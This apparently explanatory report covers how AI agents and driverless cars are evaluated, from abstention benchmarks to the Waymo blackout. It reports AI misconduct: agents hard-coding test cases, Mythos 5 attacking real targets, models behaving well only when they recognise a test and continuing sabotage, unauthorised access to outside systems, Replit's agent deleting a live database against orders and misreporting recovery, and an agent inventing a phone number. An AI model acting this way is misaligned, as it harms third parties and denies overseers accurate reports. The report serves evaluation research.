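Some tests check whether a system declines to answer, without asking it for a numerical confidence rating. For example, a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put over 35,000 unanswerable questions of this and other kinds to 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. The models in both studies are now old.

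Scoring rules may have encouraged AI systems to guess when they don't know the answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining. On a question with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 50% sure.

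Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, uses that penalty. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, which means it answered about 12% incorrectly. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Argon that share is only 4%. But a model can have a low share without knowing much, and the next lowest, 8%, belongs to a small model called LFM3-1.7B. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore recommends reporting two figures: coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

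### Agents that should have stopped

An agent that warns of a problem only after acting can do more harm than one that gives a wrong answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a customer's flight and only then noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The test has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single detail, and the agent should go ahead with one but refuse or ask about the other. It gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

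| | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have nearly the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is more likely to go ahead when it shouldn't, and Claude Opus 4.7 is more likely to hold back for no reason. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error would do.

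Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, and worst when two sources contradicted each other, where they handled only 28% of pairs correctly. That resembles the difference between loud and silent faults. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had returned evidence of it. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account prevented it.

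### Asking enough, but not too much

An agent that stops to ask about everything is of little use. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score agents on both errors. They took programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops", for instance, without defining quick. The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. If P is the share of its questions that address a real gap, and R is the share of gaps that it asks about, then

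Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has an R of 80%, but if only 8% of its questions are relevant, its overall score is 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to ask for them. Newer models score much higher in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking for early December 2026, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.6. The ranking gives one unlabelled figure per model, apparently the share of tasks solved, so it doesn't show how many needless questions each model asked. The instructions also tell agents that a knowledgeable colleague is available and when to ask.

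Agents seem to ask much less when they look up information for ordinary users. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated, though some of these were reasonable requests for confirmation. Training can make questions more useful. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about vague programming tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

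Agents may have no reason to ask about some of the information they lack. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on tasks with unclear or missing information. How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. When the goal was unclear, agents often got stuck, and an answer could have helped them finish. When a rule about what they were allowed to do was unclear or missing, they completed almost as many tasks as usual, but the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would not prevent most of these violations. An agent can't fairly be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody told it, but the damage is the same, so these cases call for built-in limits such as a spending cap.

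## Whether a staged surprise still surprises

An agent that stops and asks for help during a test may not do so in real use, because something about the test may have prepared it for trouble. Psychologists have studied the same problem in airline pilots, who practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers but rarely face a real one.

### Pilots who know what is coming

In an experiment published in 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They presented abnormal events both in the form familiar from training and in unexpected forms. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), which summarises the study, all 18 responded correctly to the familiar form. When the events came in an unexpected form, the pilots often struggled or made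 critical errors. They clearly knew the procedures, so the likely explanation is that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a procedure but little in working out which one they need.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, noted that the earlier study had not reported checking whether the pilots were actually surprised, and they included such a check in their own experiment. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. They then faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half the pilots had the stall without a warning first.

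The researchers misled the pilots by telling them that the next part of the session was about illusions of movement. Just before the unannounced stall, they asked each pilot to look away from the instruments and rate how sick he felt. The pilots rated their surprise at this stall at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 1.4 for the stall they knew about.

| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
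|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Respond promptly to stall warnings and avoid further ones | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of the delay may be because the pilots had looked away. Every pilot still recovered safely both times, so a test that recorded only whether the aircraft survived would have given 20 out of 20 in both conditions and shown no effect of surprise.

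Surprise is also easy to confuse with startle, the body's reaction to something sudden, loud or threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight short scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a display that went blank. While flying, they pressed a button to show whether each number they heard was odd or even. Pilots answered about 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, while surprise had no separate effect. The stall experiment measured how well pilots flew, not how fast they did a side task, so the two results don't conflict. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking.

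Even an unannounced event in a simulator is probably less stressful than a real one, because the pilot knows nobody can die. David Woods, who proposed graceful extensibility, has found that pilots tend to respond faster in simulators. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1*, a response that takes five to ten seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in flight.

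AI systems have no startle reflex, so that part of the pilots' difficulty doesn't apply to them. But expectation seems to matter. In the ToolMaze experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled one kind of silent fault far better after receiving a warning that tools could fail and advice on how to recover.

### Tuning to the examples

A system can also be ready for a test because its developers worked from the test's published examples. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, studied this with AI systems as the developers. They asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a written requirement and two sample cases. The coding agent could try its work on the samples, read the feedback and improve it. The evaluators then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases that the coding agent could not access.

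Five coding agents each attempted ten of these tasks, for a total of 50 runs. In 11 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples by the end of development, but those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One coding agent had written its two sample cases into the program.

Not all of the drop from over 90 to 9.9 comes from tuning to the samples. Wang and colleagues designed the unseen cases to cover parts of the requirement that the samples left out. Testing those parts is fair, since the customer asked for them in writing, but it made the unseen cases more demanding. Selecting the runs with the highest sample scores also favours runs that did well partly by luck. Many of the agents also barely worked. Across the from-scratch tasks, 58% of the unseen-case runs that the researchers traced failed basic checks, mostly by crashing or running out of time.

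The comparison is cleaner in another part of the study, where the coding agents had to improve an existing agent and the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the agent look for keywords and follow a prepared plan for each category of job in the visible set. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

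More examples didn't reliably solve the problem. In a follow-up on two tasks, two samples were much better than none, but four were no better than two, and on a slide-making task the average score fell from 33.5 to 15.2. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only three builds. The study also didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may build better agents. Whatever the exact figures, a score on cases the developer could practise on gives evaluators little evidence about performance on other cases.

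### When the model recognises the test

Fresh cases prevent developers from preparing for a test, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, met this problem while investigating an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was testing the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

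The institute then replayed the situation in simulated copies. AISI (2026) reported that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said they were being tested. That pattern has two quite different explanations, and an invented example shows why the attack rate alone can't distinguish them.

Suppose an old model attacks in 20 runs out of 100 and a new one in four. Perhaps training has made the new model less inclined to attack. Or perhaps it recognises the test in 80 of the runs and behaves well in all of them, while in the other 20 it attacks as often as the old model did. If r is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, its overall attack rate is

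r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't),

which is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or the same four runs in 100. In real use, where little looks like a test, the better-trained model might still attack in about 4% of cases, but the one that had only learned to recognise tests would attack in about 20%.

Evaluators can't tell how often a model recognises a test by counting the runs in which it mentions one, because it may recognise a test without saying so. In AISI's tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked. In a later round, models had the chance to continue an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution about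 these results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations and partly because the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

A better approach is to vary the cues that reveal a test and keep everything else the same. If a model behaves equally well when the evaluators remove an obviously artificial file name or add a realistic email history, it is less likely to be behaving well because it recognised the test. If it behaves worse, the original score was too high.

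Recognition can also make a model behave worse, since a model that believes the people around it are simulated may think that nothing it does can hurt them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned this way about the people it was targeting and gave invalid reasons for it. The attacks would be less worrying if this belief caused them, but the model also attacked frequently in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI also reports that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model may have disbelieved what it was told, but its belief in a simulation looks at least as much like an excuse for the attacks as a cause of them.

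Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that attacks has shown that it will do so in at least one set of circumstances. Good behaviour deserves more doubt, because the model may be holding back in response to the test itself.

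### What secrecy costs

The obvious way to stop developers preparing for a test is to hide its cases. SAIL-ON did this with a firewall between the teams, and ARC-AGI-3 scores its official results on unpublished games. But hiding the cases also stops outsiders from checking the results, as SAIL-ON's reviewers found.

Wang and colleagues, like Meta with Gaia2, instead published AgentSWE's unseen cases along with the marking schemes and the software that runs them. The published results remain a valid record of what the tested systems did, but a later system's high score will be harder to interpret.

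Evaluators who release their cases only after the test, as the smart-home team did, could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the cases beforehand. This short code would no longer match if anyone changed the cases, so outsiders could confirm that the evaluators hadn't swapped an awkward case for an easier one. Somebody still has to pay for a new set every round. Evaluators also have to limit how often a developer can submit, because a team that tries fifty versions against a secret test and keeps the best has learned something about the test from the scores alone.

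Even with these measures, a model can still recognise a test. A firewall keeps the designers from knowing which change is coming, but the model still sees the scenario, and an unfamiliar scenario can look just as artificial as a familiar one. Secrecy therefore works well against the problem in AgentSWE but poorly against the one AISI found.

### Drills and realistic settings

An unannounced drill during ordinary work gives fewer clues that it is a test. The warehouse's managers could lay new lines on a random night without telling the supervisors, and the robots would encounter them while working with real pallets and deadlines. Netflix applied the same principle when it deliberately caused failures in services that customers were using.

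Drills soon stop surprising people. Landman and colleagues excluded pilots who had taken part in similar experiments, and a pilot who has been misled once is likely to be suspicious the next time. With software, evaluators can restore a saved copy of an agent and surprise it afresh. But they can't restore the supervisors or the exact traffic of that night, so another team can repeat the method but not the event. It takes several drills on different nights to separate the effect of the lines from the effect of a busy shift.

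A drill also puts real people and goods at risk. If a shelf falls while both supervisors are dealing with a staged problem, the drill has made a real accident worse. At least one person should know about the drill and be able to stop it, even though the evaluators then learn nothing from that person's reactions.

Making a laboratory test more realistic can also be dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave models open internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do. The internet access let the agents reach people outside the evaluation. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it has strengthened its monitoring and the barriers around its test systems.

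Testing on a sealed copy of the internet is safer than testing on the live one, and easier to reproduce because live websites change from week to week. But a good copy is expensive to build, and a model may notice pages that never update or links that lead nowhere. The simulated replays after the July incident involved the same compromise. They couldn't harm anyone, and researchers could run them repeatedly with small changes, but they were further removed from the events they were meant to explain.

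As tests become more realistic, a model has more reason to suspect that a real situation is another test. People can also make this mistake and pass it on to the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that behaves safely only when it believes real people are involved would have given those organisations no protection.

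## Records from systems in public use

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the roads. The outage was not staged, so Waymo could not prepare its cars for it as it could for a planned test.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a traffic signal without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals on the day of the blackout. But when a situation is unclear, a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote worker sends advice rather than taking over the steering, and the car then normally drives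 on. During the blackout, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road while they waited.

### The afternoon of the blackout

Most of this timeline comes from the fullest public account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city filed with the state regulator. The start of the outage comes from Smart Cities Dive (2025) and the time of Waymo's public announcement from Mission Local (2025).

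| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of them |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
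| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |
| Shortly after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension |

Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. The calls took over two and a half hours, mostly on hold, and one staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also caused the slow answers on the hotline.

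Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, and in 96% of cases they eventually drove on. Somebody had to fetch the car in the other 64 or so cases. If most of the long stops happened at dark signals, there was roughly one long stop for every four or five signals crossed, which makes the 7,000 crossings look much less impressive.

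### A safe response that fails in numbers

Stopping to ask is often sensible for a single car. Like the warehouse robot, it should weigh the risk of carrying on against the loss from stopping, but that loss depends on what the other cars are doing. Five cars waiting at the same junction can hold up an ambulance, where one would delay only a few drivers, and each car stops without any information about whether the others have stopped too.

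The queue for help makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's staff can answer 30 requests a minute.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout | Blackout with twice the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| How often each moving car asks | Every 2 hours | Every 20 minutes | Every 20 minutes |
| Requests a minute at first | 7 | 40 | 80 |
| Cars waiting once the queue settles | Hardly any | 200 | 1,000 |
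| Wait for an answer | Almost none | 7 minutes | 33 minutes |

A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 600 cars are still moving, since together they make 30 requests a minute. All the other cars are waiting in the queue. Doubling the fleet without adding staff therefore makes the queue five times as long. A procedure can work in several outages while a fleet is small, then fail badly in a similar outage a year later, when the fleet is larger. Waymo says something similar about its own rule, which it introduced early on and which had worked in smaller outages.

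Tests of individual cars can't reveal whether many will need help at once. For example, each car in two 800-car fleets might have a 1% chance of needing help in any given hour. In the first fleet, the cars get into difficulty independently, so about eight call each hour and more than twenty almost never do. In the second, no car calls for 99 hours and then all 800 call at once. Each car has the same record in both fleets, but the second fleet gets about forty times as many calls in its worst hour. For the same reason, 829 cars in one blackout are closer to a single trial than to 829 independent ones.

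Cars in a fleet tend to fail together because they run the same software, rely on the same staff and drive on the same streets. Software agents also tend to fail together. If a thousand companies use the same model to manage their orders, an unfamiliar change in a supplier's website could cause all thousand agents to fail in the same minute.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark traffic signals "more decisively" and request remote help less often. It also revised its emergency procedures and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. But KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representatives could not tell city supervisors in March how many people it had added. The company then had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Waymo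 also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" alerts into the cars' software.

The software update should shorten the queue in the next power cut. It also removes some human checks at junctions where the lights are out, so a fair assessment would have to count crashes as well as stalls during that power cut. Because the update is specific to power cuts, smoke or earthquake damage could still trigger help requests from hundreds of cars, which would again depend on how many people were there to answer.

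Philip Koopman, who made the argument about rare surprises and fleets, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety agency, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

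Images showed Waymos blocking other Waymos. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also suggests that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's own explanation, a backlog, is plausible and fits the long waits on its hotline. However, Waymo gave the detailed records to the regulator in confidence, so outsiders can't check how much each possible cause contributed.

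The scale of the backlog evidently surprised Waymo, but some people had reason to expect it. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote staff. The city had also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message. In Lanir's terms, this was a situational surprise, and the company could have rehearsed for it.

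### The same mistake after a repair

Waymo's cars had trouble with an even more ordinary event, freeway construction. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), they drove into construction zones on 18 May 2026. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide, updated its software and resumed the rides in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered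 places where people were working. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars still run on city streets.

These incidents are good evidence that the summer's repair was insufficient, but they don't show why. The update may have failed outright, or it may have worked on closures like those in May but not on ones with a different arrangement of cones, signs and trucks. We would expect the second from Koopman's argument about fleet B, because a team that fixes one arrangement still has to deal with all the others. The failure returned after roughly three months of freeway driving, so a period of that length without failures is weak evidence that a repair has worked.

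Three cars entered the same closure, which also matters because cars running the same software are much more likely than human drivers to misread the same cones. Human drivers sometimes follow each other into a closed lane, but they differ in attention and experience, so one of them may notice. The company can stop the error from spreading just as quickly by routing other cars around the closure, but only if the first car or somebody watching recognises the mistake.

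### What the 82% covers

Waymo's safety record is nevertheless very good by the usual measure, injury crashes per million miles. Waymo reports a rate of 0.67 over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

The human figure comes from police records, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opens are a useful check because Waymo doesn't adjust their human rate for underreporting. They also show a reduction of 82%.

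*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund, covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It also found that the cars crashed less than human drivers, with 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so a collision puts fewer people at risk. That probably explains some of the gap in injury crashes, but not most of it.

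The blackout barely affects these averages. If each of the 829 cars had driven 100 miles that day, they would have added 83,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. A car that stalls without touching anything doesn't count as a crash, so the ambulance's 40-minute delay would be missing from the statistics even if it had harmed the patient. Even if the blackout had led to 50 extra injury crashes in one afternoon, which would have been a disaster for the company and the city, Waymo's overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 77%.

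So the cars can be much safer than human drivers on an ordinary trip and still handle a city-wide emergency badly. The average matters most to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver, but a fire chief also needs to know how many cars might stop at once and how long moving them would take. The average also doesn't show whether the cars are safe near freeway construction crews, because the figures for human drivers leave out freeways.

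Waymo estimates that its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, so it would be just as wrong to treat the blackout as proof that the cars are dangerous overall. A city that banned them because of the blackout would probably have more injuries. It could instead reduce the risk of a repeat by limiting the size of the fleet until the company can support more cars.

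### Agents with access to live systems

Failures by software agents are much less well documented. One of the best-known cases is from July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. By Lemkin's account, posted online at the time, the agent deleted the application's live database despite orders to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

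Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The other details rest mainly on one customer's posts and screenshots. The agent wrote that it had panicked, and newspapers repeated this, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. The explanation may only be the sort of thing a person would write after such a mistake.

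The false statement about recovery may be the more useful part of the case. Agents in fault experiments had reported wrong totals from incomplete data, and here an agent gave wrong advice about recovery to a user who had just lost a database. A less persistent user might have given up or started rebuilding the records by hand. Masad announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, which limits the damage when an agent deletes something, whatever the cause.

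In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, describes how a larger failure of this kind might unfold. The piece responds to a proposal by Boris Tane, the founder of a company that wants AI agents to answer alerts when a computer system breaks down. The agents would fix what they could and call a person only when they were stuck, so they would need permission to change the system without asking.

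Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but worries about a complicated failure in which the agent doesn't realise it is stuck. It tries a repair, makes things worse and tries again. The people who then step in have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, and the agent may still be making changes. Hochstein argues that more capable agents won't necessarily make this easier, because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more like a person's.

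Hochstein supports this prediction with analogies to aircraft accidents rather than a record of such an outage. People also make outages worse, and an agent that fixes most faults in seconds could prevent more damage than it causes. The disagreement with Tane is about whether agents can tell when to hand over. Tests of whether agents hold back appropriately suggest that they often can't, though newer models ask better questions.

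Engineers could test the prediction by injecting a fault that the agent can't repair and measuring how long people take to restore the system, once with the agent acting first and once without it. They should also check that people can stop the agent with a single command, because it could otherwise keep undoing their repairs during an outage.

### Long trials in the real world

Evaluators can also put an agent into the real world and watch it closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls such trials open-world evaluations. The agent typically works on one task that would take a person days or weeks, and it often deals with real services and users. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators then read the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score. The category is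 loose, and the paper includes some trials that ran in a closed environment.

The survey includes a team of Claude agents that wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into computer instructions) for about $20,000. Another agent ran a small office shop with real customers and money. In a project called AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which might have counted as harmless in a test with simulated inboxes.

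In their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They meant the programming to be easy and wanted to see whether the agent could handle accounts, certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms, much of which doesn't appear in coding tests.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. In that last case, it asked for help and then found a stored access key that let it continue without signing in. But when a form required a phone number, the agent invented one without asking. A test that recorded only whether the app reached the store would not have detected the invented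 number.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have encouraged the agent to invent the number, because they had told it that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help. The agent also surprised them by reorganising its work without any instruction, which cut the cost of checking whether Apple had reached a decision from $35 an hour to $3. Even so, about $975 of the roughly $1,000 total went on waiting for Apple, and only $25 on building and submitting the app.

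One success shows that an agent can do a task but gives little evidence of how often it will. A system that succeeds only 5% of the time may still succeed on its single attempt. When people help the agent, it is also hard to tell how much it achieved alone. Because websites change, nobody can repeat the trial exactly or use two such trials to rank models reliably. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and publishing the logs, as they did. Reviewers can still miss things, since the logs of long trials can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

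A real setting also does not guarantee that anything difficult will happen. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the trial gives no evidence about how the agent would have responded to a rejection. To find out, an evaluator would have to keep running the trial until a rejection occurred, or submit an app with a deliberate flaw. Submitting a flawed app would waste the reviewers' time and make the trial a staged test again.

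### What goes unrecorded

Public records contain events that evaluators failed to imagine, and they show how systems affect people who never agreed to be part of a test. For example, a simulation of a single car would not have produced a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. But the people who know most about a failure often have reasons not to publish what they know. When state officials asked Waymo about the blackout in January 2026, a representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the 1,593 long stops the following month, but not their locations or how long each one lasted.

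The city's records were also incomplete. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Those 42 incidents are fewer than 3% of the long stops that Waymo counted over roughly the same hours. Many stops probably bothered nobody, but the city says its staff were too busy with the emergency to record everything. Records can therefore be least complete for the most serious events. Waymo told KQED that emergency workers had to move its cars twice, whereas the city had documented at least four incidents.

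The meaning of a figure can also change as people repeat it. KQED reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was the number of stops. The area had only 829 robotaxis, so the figure can't be used to calculate the share of the fleet that failed.

A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the systems were used. The insurers' institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars. Neither company published its mileage, so nobody can tell from these counts whose cars were safer per mile. In the Replit case, the public likewise doesn't know how many other agents worked on live databases that month without deleting anything.

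Incident reports also come too late for the people in the first incident. Recording less serious events, such as long stops, slow answers to requests and cars that enter a closure and back out again, can give earlier warning. If Waymo's engineers had tracked the longest wait for help in each of its earlier, smaller outages and compared it with the growth of the fleet, they might have foreseen the limit. They can now replay the requests from 20 December with twice as many cars to find out how many staff they would need in the next blackout.

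## What official test rules and standards ask for

California barred Waymo's cars from freeways only after they had repeatedly entered work zones. Regulators would rather see evidence before release, but they can't ask a developer to prove that a system copes with events nobody has listed. Instead they ask for things such as a record of how the developer searched for dangerous situations, or a written argument that the system is safe, along with a plan for finding out if the argument is wrong.

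### Shrinking the unknown

A car can cause a crash even when every part works as designed. For example, a working camera may be unable to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards like this, which arise because a design or specification isn't good enough. The low sun is a triggering condition, ISO's term for circumstances that bring out a weakness in the design. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions.

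ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. These examples are invented:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a school bus, as engineers have confirmed on a test track | Low sun hides pedestrians from the camera, as engineers have found in road tests |
| Unknown | The car would give way to a horse and cart, but nobody has checked | The car would mistake a mirrored truck for open road, but nobody has found out |

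A scenario unknown to one company may already be in another's test plan. Road tests and simulations turn unknown scenarios into known ones. Engineers can then deal with the hazardous ones by improving the car or restricting when and where it drives.

ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, explains in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* that the developer must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting an unknown, unsafe one is low enough.

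The developer decides how low, because ISO lets the acceptance criterion be either a number or a description. One of its examples is an accident every X kilometres, with X based on traffic statistics. A developer that chooses a million kilometres needs, by the rule of three, about three million kilometres without an accident from an unknown cause. If one happens after two million, engineers can fix the cause, but the repaired car is a new version with no record of its own. If there are a great many rare kinds of surprise, as there were for fleet B, the repair barely reduces the unknown hazardous part.

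The standard also covers remote assistance where it can create a hazard, so a developer following the standard should consider what happens when the assistance service is overloaded. The standard is voluntary, and ISO doesn't check the results. The developer decides whether its evidence is good enough, unless a customer or regulator insists on an outside opinion.

### Safety cases and failed assumptions

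A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In an example from Koopman (2021), the claim is that a car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that it detects them and steers around them, or stops if it can't. Each of these steps needs its own evidence from tests, analysis or simulation.

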